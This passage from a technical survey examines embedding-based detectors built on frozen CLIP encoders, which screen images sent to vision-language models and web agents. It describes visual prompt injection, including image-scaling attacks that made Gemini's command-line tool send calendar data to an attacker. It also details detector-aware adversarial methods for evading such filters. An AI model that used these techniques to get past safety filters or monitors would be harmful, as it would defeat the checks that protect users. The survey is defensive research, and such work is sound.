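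The benign test examples came from the same dataset as the benign training examples, MM-Vet, so a detector could do well just by recognising MM-Vet and flagging everything else. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* by adding benign examples from other sources, such as questions about medical scans. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. It still caught 95% of the jailbreaks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

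They also showed that the original test was easy. Using embeddings from FLAVA, another encoder for images and text, they measured each input's Mahalanobis distance from the benign examples. This simple method used no jailbreaks in training, yet its AUROC was 0.977, higher than the figure Nian and colleagues report for JailDAM.

On a harder benchmark with several benign sources and an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, JailDAM caught 70.6% of attacks at an FPR of 27.1%. Hua and colleagues added a second autoencoder, trained on malicious examples, and scored each input by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. The TPR rose to 93.4%, and the FPR fell slightly to 24.4%. Training on known attacks evidently helps a detector distinguish attacks from unfamiliar benign inputs. A logistic regression on FLAVA embeddings did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.617, even though it was also trained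 on malicious examples.

A detector trained only on benign input may catch new attacks, but it also flags new kinds of harmless input as attacks. This is a serious drawback for a web agent, which will keep visiting pages that aren't in the training set.

### Pictures from unfamiliar generators

Frozen embeddings look more promising in research on detecting AI-generated images, where detectors face a distribution shift whenever a new image generator comes out. A network trained from scratch tends to learn the traces left by the generators in its training set, and to label images without those traces as real.

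*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) used a frozen CLIP encoder to avoid this. Its detector, UnivFD, either compares an image's embedding with the nearest stored real and generated examples or passes it to a single linear layer. UnivFD worked considerably better on unfamiliar generators than networks trained from scratch did. Soon afterwards, Cozzolino and colleagues found that their linear SVM also worked on many generators missing from its few training examples.

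The original CLIP version largely fails on images from newer generators, but the method itself still works. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on several frozen encoders, using generated pictures only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured accuracy on three kinds of test, where guessing would give 50%. GenImage contains eight mostly older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. The "in the wild" column averages four collections from social media and internet forums. AIGI-Now covers nine recent generators, including GPT-4o.

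| Frozen encoder | GenImage | In the wild | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (UnivFD) | 81.7% | 61.7% | 53.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 93.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| DINOv3 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 86.4% |

*WAInjectBench* used the original CLIP, so a newer encoder would be easy to try there. MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3 are all much more recent. The first two learn from images and captions, as CLIP does, while DINOv3 learns from images alone.

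Zhou and colleagues think the newer encoders do better because their training data contained many AI-generated pictures. To test this, they compared the embeddings of generated pictures with those of various words. The original CLIP tended to match the pictures to words such as "portrait" or "urban", while Perception Encoder usually matched them to "AI generated". Perception Encoder's best match for pictures from a Midjourney forum was "midjourney_images".

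Zhou and colleagues also compared the ordinary DINOv3 with a version trained only on satellite images, which should include no generated pictures. On one of the collections from the internet, the ordinary version recognised 89.5% of generated pictures and the satellite version 12.1%. However, the satellite version was also trained on far fewer images and no everyday photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence because its embeddings may be worse at describing such pictures. The word matches are more convincing, though they rightly do not claim that the matches prove the cause.

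If the explanation is correct, it gives little reason to expect the same improvement on attacks. The web contains many AI-generated pictures with captions that identify them as such, but probably very few screenshots with perturbations aimed at web agents, and hardly any with a caption that mentions the attack.

Cozzolino and colleagues concluded that their CLIP detector relied very little on low-level traces. This helps it detect images from generators it was not trained on, which leave different traces, but a similar detector may miss a faint perturbation, which consists almost entirely of low-level traces.

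Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to detecting a perturbation. They used real photographs that had been passed through an image generator's compression and decompression stage, which leaves the content unchanged but alters the fine detail. Heads on the newer encoders flagged between 0.4% and 17% of these pictures. A head that learns to recognise fully generated pictures therefore doesn't also learn to recognise subtle pixel changes. The embeddings may still contain a usable trace of those changes, since the heads had never trained on such examples.

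Researchers disagree on whether the encoder should stay frozen for this task. Zhou and colleagues also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes an encoder by training small additions to its weights. With the stronger of two settings, Perception Encoder's accuracy on one collection of internet images fell from 95.9% to 63.5%. In contrast, *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that LoRA gave the best results on unfamiliar generators, with an average AUROC of 0.995, also after training only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test images may explain the difference, since internet images have usually also been compressed and edited.

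### When the head learns the wrong difference

A head can do worse than guessing on unfamiliar images. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* trained one on SynthCLIC, a set of photographs paired with high-quality generated versions. The generated versions looked cleaner and more polished than the photographs, and the head scored pictures with that look as more likely to be generated. Its AUROC was 0.921 on SynthCLIC's test images but 0.094 on CNNSpot, a benchmark of mostly older generators. Pictures from those older generators are often low-resolution and visibly flawed, so the head usually rated them as more real than the real photographs.

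A head trained on CNNSpot learned quite a different direction. After accounting for how embeddings vary, the cosine similarity between the two heads' directions was −0.207, so they pointed slightly away from each other. Both heads worked well on their own data, so a developer could not have detected the reversal from those results.

In the same study, training on several datasets together helped a lot. On an outside benchmark with many generators, heads trained on a single dataset had a mean average precision between 0.66 and 0.79, where guessing gives about 0.5 if both classes are equally common. A head trained on three datasets scored 0.93. A conventional network trained on the same three datasets scored only 0.80, so the CLIP embeddings also contributed.

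A detector trained on a large set of images can still fail on images from other sources. For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. UnivFD with its original training was right 52.9% of the time, and retraining it on 12,660 of the new images raised that to 78.5%. But on DailyBench, a benchmark from another research group, the retrained detector correctly labelled 91.6% of generated pictures and only 14.2% of real ones. On a third benchmark, it correctly labelled 32.5% of real pictures.

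The retrained UnivFD was trained on images from 26 generators but still failed, mainly because the real photographs were new to it. None of the 17 detectors that Ding and colleagues trained on the new images reached 70% accuracy on either outside benchmark, so the problem was not specific to CLIP. Anyone protecting a web agent should therefore collect varied benign pages as carefully as varied attacks.

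The choice of training images can matter more than the complexity of the head. *SSAFE* (2026) uses a single linear layer on Perception Encoder embeddings and attributes its good results on unfamiliar kinds of image to carefully selected training data. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that Perception Encoder separates real and generated images more clearly than DINOv3, yet a linear head on it does worse on images from the internet. The embeddings contain the necessary information, but a randomly initialised head trained on limited data doesn't find the direction that best separates real from generated images. The paper suggests guiding the head with text descriptions such as "a real photo" and "AI generated".

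A developer can also adapt the head after deployment. Ou (2025), in *CLIP Embeddings for AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained small heads on CLIP embeddings and got about 95% accuracy on CIFAKE, a public dataset of small images. Ou then retrained them on 52 images from a new collection of 260 landscapes, animals and portraits, and accuracy on the other 208 was about 85%. Collecting 52 examples and retraining the head takes little work. But when the images are attacks on an agent, somebody first has to notice the attack and save copies of it, and the detector may miss it until then.

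## What is lost before the classifier sees the image?

Retraining the head helps only if the embedding still contains evidence of the attack. Software first shrinks the image and often crops it, and the encoder then condenses what remains into the 512 numbers that the head receives. If an attacked image and a harmless one produce the same 512 numbers, any head will give them the same score.

### Shrinking and cropping a screenshot

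OpenAI's standard preprocessing for CLIP scales an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 square. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to 398 by 224, and the crop keeps 56% of its width. This removes a strip 420 pixels wide from each side of the original screenshot, so a notification 380 pixels wide in the bottom right corner is lost entirely.

Small text in the middle becomes illegible. Letters 12 pixels high shrink to 2.5 pixels, which is too few for a capital E because its three bars and the gaps between them need at least five rows. Each of the 49 squares that ViT-B/32 processes covers about 154 by 154 screen pixels, enough for a whole button and its label.

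Shrinking also weakens faint perturbations, because each pixel of the small image is roughly an average of 23 screen pixels. If a perturbation alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by four steps, the average barely changes. Independent random changes shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{23}$, or 4.8. Aichberger and colleagues accounted for the target model's own resizing when they fitted their Malicious Image Patches, but an attacker who does this has no reason to make the patch survive a detector's stronger reduction. This may be why the simple detector in *WAInjectBench* caught a few perturbed product photos but none of the screenshots that contained them.

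A developer can avoid the crop or keep more detail, at different costs:

| Method | Share of screen covered | Height of a 12-pixel letter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard resize and crop | 56% | 2.5 pixels | 1 pass |
| Squash the screen into a square | 100% | 2.5 pixels, but very narrow | 1 pass |
| Shrink the whole screen and pad it | 100% | 1.4 pixels | 1 pass |
| Two overlapping crops | 100% | 2.5 pixels | 2 passes |
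| Tiles at half size | 100% | 6 pixels | 15 passes |
| Tiles at full size | 100% | 12 pixels | 45 passes |
| ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input, standard crop | 56% | 3.7 pixels | 1 pass, about 40 times the arithmetic |

Padding covers the whole screen without distortion using the least computation, but it makes the letters even smaller. Two overlapping crops avoid this shrinking but require one extra pass. For small text, tiling is a better use of computing power than the larger encoder. ViT-L/14 has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B/32 and processes 576 squares instead of 49. One pass therefore takes almost as much computation as 45 passes of the smaller encoder, but the letters are still less than four pixels high. At 6 milliseconds per pass, 45 tiles take 0.27 seconds on an A100, or a little over two minutes a day for an agent that takes 500 screenshots daily.

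Tiling complicates training and calibration. The developer has to label each tile, since most tiles of an attacked screenshot are harmless. More tiles also create more chances for a false alarm, which the operator can allow for by setting the threshold using the highest tile score from each benign screenshot. A pop-up split between tiles may be harder to recognise. Overlapping the tiles can prevent this but requires more passes through CLIP.

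### One vector for the whole screen

Even if the pixels of an attack survive, the encoder mixes them with everything else on the screen. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the pooled vector is the plain average of the 49 squares' vectors, that the squares' scores vary independently, and that an attack raises the score of each square it covers by $d$ standard deviations. Averaging divides the ordinary variation by $\sqrt{49} = 7$, so an attack on $k$ squares raises the score of the whole image by

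$$\frac{k\,d/49}{1/7} = \frac{k\,d}{7}$$

standard deviations. The alternative is to score each square separately and keep the highest score. If scores follow bell curves and the operator accepts an FPR of 1% per image, the two methods have these TPRs:

| Attack | Pooled vector | Highest square |
|---|---|---|
| One square, $d = 3$ | 3% | 30% |
| Seven squares, $d = 3$ | 75% | 92% |
| All 49 squares, $d = 0.5$ | 88% | 6% |

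Pooling almost hides an attack on a single square. But it works far better for a faint perturbation spread over the whole screen, because it adds up evidence too weak to detect in any one square. A detector for both kinds of attack could use both scores. The percentages are only illustrative, because the real encoder weights the squares unequally and squares on the same page tend to look alike.

*MINER* (2026) used frozen encoders to search for images containing a named rare object. The correct image ranked first 41% of the time when the object covered less than 0.1% of the image, and 76% of the time when it covered more than 10%. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, an icon of about 45 by 45 pixels covers 0.1% of the area, and a 400 by 200 pop-up covers 3.9%. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) reports that whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 work well for large, centred objects and less well for small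 or off-centre ones.

Clutter is another problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that as the number of objects in an image grows, the image's embedding moves away from the embedding of each object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, it is no closer to those names than the embedding of random noise is. Most web pages contain far more than eight items. However, the experiment measured only the match to names. A trained classifier can use any direction in the embedding, so it could still pick up some trace of a pop-up.

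Encoding parts of the image separately helps if the parts are small enough. *PCLM* (2026) located objects with a frozen CLIP encoder that took inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. On small objects in COCO, average precision rose from 27.7% with one view of the whole image to 39.1% with four windows and 41.7% with nine. *MINER* used crops of 60% of the image's size, which enlarge an object by a factor of only 1.7. These crops improved the success rate by at most four percentage points, with no measurable difference for the smallest objects. Scoring overlapping crops also helped OpenAI's DALL·E 3 filter find small offensive areas.

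*Beyond Resolution* (2026) notes that researchers commonly attribute failures on small objects to clutter, limited resolution or lost detail. Using separate windows reduces all three problems at once, so its success does not show which one matters most.

### When the target model gets a different picture

The target model may scale the image differently from the detector and so receive content that the detector does not. In the most common case, the attacker needs no special technique, because a target model that accepts screenshots at nearly full size can read an instruction in 12-pixel letters that CLIP's preprocessing makes illegible.

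The encoders can also differ in how well they pick up faint text. For their hackathon project *Visual Prompt Injection Detection*, Poupart and Kerboua (2023) put nearly invisible text on a picture of an orange. GPT-4V followed the text rather than the picture, while LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, ignored the text. They then compared the picture's CLIP embedding with those of 80 other images, half fruit and half text, and the embedding did not register as text. They tested only one picture and looked at only two directions in the embedding, so a trained head might still have detected the text. Still, the result illustrates how a target model with a better encoder can follow text that a CLIP detector misses.

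An attacker can also make text that becomes legible only when software shrinks the image. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several commercial products, including Google Assistant and Google's Gemini command-line tool, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The Gemini tool was configured to act without asking the user for confirmation, and a harmless-looking picture led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The effect depends on the scaling algorithm and the software library, so a detector that shrinks the image with different software may produce a picture without the text.

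*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% for such images on Gemini 2.5 Flash over a range of scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for simpler attacks that do not adapt to the model's responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested 300 images on four commercial models. They counted a success only if the model reported the hidden instruction in a shrunken copy but not in the 512-by-512-pixel original.

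| Size of the shrunken copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

These images are therefore dangerous mainly to systems that make tiny thumbnails. A CLIP detector working at 224 by 224 would usually get an image with illegible text, even though the target model could read the text at 64 by 64. In a test with web pages, the images made agents report the hidden instruction much more often, but the agents took a harmful action in only about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for baseline images. The attacks by Trail of Bits are more worrying because they worked with the scaling that real products used.

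The most direct fix is to give the detector the image that the target model receives after resizing. CLIP's preprocessing may then shrink it again, so some mismatch can remain. A detector that reuses the target model's encoder pass, as Wan and Yang's does, avoids this problem. Customers of a commercial model can use neither option if the provider does not disclose how it scales images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. It also recommends showing users the version that the model receives, but this helps little when an agent works unattended.

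Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the text in the 512-pixel image with the text in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects the image if text consistently appears in the small copies but not in the large one. On 70 attacks, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of the 70 clean images. With so few clean images, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 4%. Blurring, compressing or otherwise filtering the image before the model received it made almost no difference. The main drawback of ScaleGuard is that it has to read the text in ten versions of every image, which takes more computation than an embedding and a linear head.

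### Harm that depends on the accompanying text

Some harm depends on the text that accompanies an image, so it cannot be found in the image alone at any resolution. A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and "I've always wondered what falling feels like" can be an idle remark, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide. This example comes from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 8,187 image–text pairs. Human annotators labelled the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe.

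The labels limit how well an image-only detector could do. The annotators judged 2,689 combinations unsafe but only 2,092 images. Even if every unsafe image belonged to an unsafe combination, a perfect detector of unsafe images would miss 22% of the unsafe combinations. In fact, some unsafe images came with legitimate questions, such as one about a historical event, and flagging those would be a false alarm. The 22% reflects how Palaskar and colleagues chose their examples and is a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

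Large models have difficulty with such combinations too. Vision-language models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when both the image and the text were plainly unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when each was safe and only the combination was unsafe. The lower figures probably come from at most 126 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

A separate text filter catches some of what an image detector misses, because the text is often harmful by itself. But an attacker can move the request from the text into the image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guard models on the same harmful requests as typed text and as pictures of that text. Two text-only guards blocked 100% and 81% of the typed requests and none of the pictures. A guard that took both text and images blocked 99% of each.

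Adding the scores of two separate filters does not solve the problem either. Suppose that image A is harmful with text 1 and harmless with text 2, while image B is harmful with text 2 and harmless with text 1. If the total score is $f(\text{image}) + g(\text{text})$, then

$$S(A,1) + S(B,2) = S(A,2) + S(B,1).$$

The scores of the two harmful pairs add up to the same total as those of the two harmless pairs, so no threshold can separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. A linear head on the two concatenated embeddings has the same limitation. The classifier needs a term that depends on both embeddings at once.

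Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, built such a classifier on a frozen CLIP model. Its inputs are the image embedding $u$, the text embedding $v$, their difference $u - v$, their coordinate-wise product, and their cosine similarity. With 512-dimensional embeddings, that makes 2,049 inputs to a small neural network. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 on a dataset in which many of the images and texts are harmless separately. However, Guan and colleagues give no results for the image or the text alone, so it is unclear how much combining them helped. *CSR-Bench* (2026) concludes that existing safety datasets contain very few cases where the harm arises only from the combination of image and text.

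More suitable training data is now available. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,115 pairs of examples with the same question but different images, where only one example in each pair is safe. One question asks how to configure attachments to "shoot a group of people from a long distance", which would be innocent with a picture of a camera but not with one of a rifle. A classifier that ignores the image cannot get more than half of these examples right. Wu and colleagues edited safe images into unsafe ones for some pairs and did the reverse for others, so that a classifier would not simply learn to recognise edited images.

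Context can also span several images. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a set with a railway scene, an approaching train and a solitary figure. Each picture is harmless, but together they suggest self-harm. A detector that scores one image at a time cannot connect them.

For a web agent, the missing context may be in the page's code. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a fake notice of an expired session has the attacker's address in the code but not in the screenshot. A genuine notice could look identical in a screenshot, and then even an encoder with unlimited resolution could not tell the two apart.

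## What happens when an attack is designed against the detector?

An attacker who knows about an embedding detector can usually get past it. In most of the tests described so far, the attacker tried only to mislead the target model. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker optimises the image to mislead the model and evade the detector at the same time.

### Two constraints

Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The attacker needs

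$$M(x') = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x') < t, \qquad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $M$ is the target model, $y$ is the output the attacker wants, $s$ is the detector's score and $t$ is its threshold. If there is no detector, the attacker has the same problem without the constraint $s(x') < t$.

Attackers keep changes to an image within the cap $\varepsilon$ so that people don't notice them, but nobody enforces the cap, and a user who uploads a jailbreak image can ignore it. Someone who posts a harmful picture has no target model to mislead, so the picture only has to look the same to people and get past the filter.

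The constraint on the score is easy to optimise because the encoder and the linear head are both differentiable. This means that anyone with their weights can compute how a small change to each colour value would affect the score. In the linear approximation used earlier, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the embedding by $J\delta$, so it changes the logit by

$$w \cdot J\delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = J^\top w.$$

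If no colour value can change by more than $\varepsilon$, the logit can fall by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The sum has 150,528 terms for ViT-B/32, so tiny effects add up. With a cap of 4/255, a fall of 0.9 requires an average $|g_i|$ of only about 0.0004, which means that taking a typical colour value from its minimum to its maximum would change the logit by that amount.

### The geometry of evasion

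When embeddings have length 1, the logit depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the embedding and the head's weights:

$$\text{logit} = \|w\|\cos\theta + b.$$

The toy head from earlier has $w = (4, -2, 1)$, $b = -0.5$ and a threshold of 0.93. It flags an image with the embedding (0.88, 0, 0.47), which has a logit of 3.5 and a $p$ of 0.97. This embedding is 29 degrees from $w$. At the threshold, the logit is 2.59 and the angle is 48 degrees, so the image passes once its embedding turns about 18 degrees directly away from $w$, for example to (0.77, 0.28, 0.57). The old and new embeddings still have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

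A more confident score does not necessarily mean a larger safety margin. If the developer multiplied the weights, the constant and the threshold's logit by ten, flagged images would get scores much closer to 1, but the required turn would still be 18 degrees.

The direction in which an attack turns the embedding matters as much as the size of the turn. The score from a linear head on 512 numbers depends only on the embedding's component along the weight vector $w$. An attacker can therefore use the other 511 directions to mislead the target model without changing the score. For the same reason, an attacker who does not know $w$ may turn the embedding a long way without lowering the score.

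### How far can small pixel changes move a real embedding?

Very small perturbations can ruin CLIP's own classifications. Schlarmann and colleagues found that ViT-B/32 classified 62.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly before an attack and none after it, when the attack changed colour values by at most 2/255.

This does not prove that such an attack can turn an embedding by 18 degrees, because a much smaller turn can produce a wrong label. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.25 to a wrong one, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Turning the image's embedding by less than five degrees is then enough to bring it closer to the wrong caption than to the right one.

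In other experiments, the attacker had to move embeddings further. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) classified pictures as neutral, suggestive or pornographic by finding the most similar of 1,500 labelled images. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this method correctly classified 91.6% of pornographic test pictures. After the attacker changed pixel values by up to 8/255, it correctly classified 4.2%, and 89.0% had a neutral image as their closest match. The attacker did not have the 1,500 labelled images and only moved each picture's embedding towards those of a few other neutral pictures.

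Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and adjusted it, with no limit on the changes, until its CLIP embedding resembled that of a particular photograph. The result looked like meaningless noise to a person. If the two embeddings were identical, no classifier head could tell the images apart.

### Where the test comes from

The standard way to test detectors comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They examined ten detectors from seven then-recent papers and got past all of them. They tested three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who had its weights, and one who knew how it worked but didn't have its weights.

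Several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked resembled an embedding detector. One was a small network that took its input from the inner layers of the image classifier it protected. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still targeted only the classifier, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, they completely defeated the detector, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

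Another detector applied linear support vector machines to the classifier's inner layers. Its developers had reported that its first stage caught 80% of perturbed images with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, that stage caught 62% of perturbed handwritten digits and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that in 80% of cases the attacked image lay in a denser region than its original. A kernel density score, like the one Hasanebrahimi and colleagues later applied to CLIP, relies on the opposite pattern, with attacked images in emptier regions than clean ones.

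Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One used patterns that are rare in clean images of handwritten digits. The border of these images is nearly always black, and ordinary attacks had changed the border pixels. An attacker could have left them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective, because an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two. They advised researchers to show that a detector withstands an attacker who has full knowledge of it, and to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

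*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack. The paper also recommends trying several attacks on each image and counting the detector as successful on that image only if all of them fail. For example, if two attacks each get a different half of the images past a detector, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both can get every image through.

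Adaptive tests soon became common, but many were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all came with an adaptive test, but the new attacks got past all thirteen defences. The developers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The original tests often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence. Others optimised a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. An attack may therefore fail because the tester put in too little effort rather than because the detector is strong.

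One general attack method is especially relevant to embedding detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image and alters the malicious one until a network's internal representations of the two are nearly the same. Any detector that uses this representation then gives both images nearly the same score, whatever type of classifier it applies to the representation. If the target is a CLIP classifier, the same alteration can both fool the target and evade the detector. For example, a dog photograph altered to match the embedding of an ordinary ship photograph is labeled "ship" and gets a benign score from the detector.

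This shortcut does not extend directly to hijacking an agent, because no ordinary picture makes a model write the attacker's exact command. But the target and the detector may use different parts of CLIP's output. As Schlarmann and colleagues note, LLaVA takes the vectors of all the image squares from the encoder's second-to-last layer. If the detector uses only the pooled vector from the last layer, an attacker has some freedom to change LLaVA's input without greatly changing the detector's.

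### Detector-aware attacks on CLIP scores

Wan and Yang, and Krakover and colleagues, reported high detection rates, but against attacks that were not designed to evade their detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far included a detector-aware test. They compared their response-profile detector, which uses similarities to 70 text prompts, with four scores computed directly from CLIP embeddings, all using ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUROCs.

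| Detector | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: CW | CIFAR-10: Flow | STL-10: PGD | STL-10: CW | STL-10: Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.690 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.640 | 0.768 | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Kernel density | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.617 | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
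| Response profile | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.860 | 0.814 | 0.841 |

Without detector-aware attacks, the response-profile detector had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.999 on the same datasets and types of attack. Its AUROCs were much lower under detector-aware attacks, but the two set-ups may differ in other ways. For the detector-aware comparison, the paper specifies one variant of ViT-B/16, and all five detectors got the same number of samples. The paper doesn't report how the other four detectors did in this set-up without detector-aware attacks, so it is not clear how far their AUROCs fell.

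The strength of the attack is an even bigger unknown. The paper says only that the attacked images were made separately for each detector, with detector-aware optimisation. It does not give the objective, the cap on pixel changes in this test, or the share of images that still misled CLIP. That share matters because an image that gets past the detector but no longer misleads CLIP is not a successful attack.

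For the same reason, the response profile's higher AUROC is hard to interpret. Its score uses maxima, rankings and slightly altered copies of the image, so it changes less smoothly than a plain distance does. The profile may be harder to evade, or this optimiser may just have worked poorly on it. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, which is a good reason to take the second possibility seriously.

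AUROC is also a poor measure of evasion. Suppose the threshold gives an FPR of 1%, and the attacker stops optimising as soon as an image scores just below it. The detector then catches no attacks, but each attacked image still scores higher than 99% of benign ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. An attacker who keeps optimising could push the AUROC towards zero. The figures in the table could therefore come from attacks that nearly all got through or from attacks that mostly failed. The TPR at a fixed threshold, counting only images that still mislead the target, would show which.

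### Attacks on filters for harmful and generated pictures

LAION, the group behind the large public image collections, used an embedding detector for harmful pictures to remove about 176 million links from one of them. The detector is a small head on CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 240,000 examples. Croce and colleagues attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attacker's knowledge | Unsafe images flagged |
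|---|---|
| No attack | 99.6% |
| CLIP's weights, but not the head | 28.2% |
| CLIP's weights and the head | 0% |

The attack could also make safe pictures look unsafe to the detector. The detector correctly passed 98.2% of safe pictures, but only 13.1% after an attacker without access to the head had perturbed them. Someone could use this to get harmless pictures removed, or to flood an operator with false alarms until the operator turns the filter off.

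Detectors of AI-generated images are just as vulnerable. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven of them, including UnivFD, the linear head on frozen CLIP embeddings. The attacks perturbed both real and generated images, so an AUROC of 0 means the detector ranked every generated image below every real one. The table shows results for four of the seven detectors, with perturbations of up to 16/255. On clean images, all four had AUROCs above 0.8.

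| Attack built on | UnivFD | CLIP with intermediate layers | Conventional network A | Conventional network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CLIP with intermediate layers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Conventional network A | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Conventional network B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| The six detectors other than the one tested | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

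An attack built on one CLIP detector also defeats another. Vectors from intermediate layers, which helped Wan and Yang catch attacks not designed against the detector, gave no protection here. But attacks built on conventional networks barely affected UnivFD.

The last row does not prove that an attack can defeat a detector of an unfamiliar type, because when Eddoubi and colleagues held out UnivFD, two of the remaining six detectors also used CLIP. Linear heads on DINOv2 are a fairer test, since none of the seven detectors uses a related encoder. An attack on all seven lowered the AUROC of one such head from 0.85 to 0.73, a real loss but much smaller than the one in the last row.

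Generic damage to the images explains little of the drop in AUROC. At each of the three caps tested, random noise lowered the held-out detectors' AUROC by 10% to 16% on average, while the attacks lowered it by 65% to 87%.

The attacker's task in both groups of tests is easier than hijacking an agent, because the altered picture does not have to make another model do anything. The tests show that the constraint on the detector's score is easy to satisfy by itself, but they don't test how hard it is to satisfy while also making a target model write an exact command.

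### Does secrecy help?

A developer can keep the head, the training images and the threshold private, but anybody can download CLIP. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection keeping these private gives. Its main target was a detector of AI-generated images with a two-layer head on frozen CLIP embeddings. The attacker knew the encoder and trained a substitute head on it. Perturbations were limited to 8/255.

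| What the attacker lacked | Correctly classified images that the attack reversed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The head | 100% |
| The head and all but 200 of its training images | 98.5% |
| The same, and the alterations applied to the images during training | 96.0% |
| The head and all of its training images | 85.0% |
| The same, and the alterations applied during training | 70.0% |

Hiding only the classifier head from the attacker made no difference. The head's depth hardly mattered either, as the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against heads with one, two or three layers.

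However, only 50% of attacks succeeded when Musso and colleagues pushed the embedding away from its original position without using the substitute head. This fits the geometry above, because turning the embedding a long way in the wrong direction can leave the score unchanged. It also fits the results on LAION's filter, where an attacker without a substitute head failed on 28.2% of unsafe images.

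The training images are more useful to keep secret. Two heads trained on similar images for the same task tend to learn similar directions, so an attack on one also lowers the other's score. Different images can produce different heads, like the two described earlier that pointed in slightly opposite directions. A head trained on images from private incident reports may therefore be harder to imitate than one trained on a public benchmark. Even so, the attack in the last row of the table worked on 70% of images.

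Hiding which encoder the detector uses helps more, but how much depends on which encoders the attacker and detector use. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin, another pretrained image encoder, about 56% of the time. Attacks built on DINOv2 succeeded against the CLIP detector 31% of the time, while attacks built on CLIP or Swin succeeded against a DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time.

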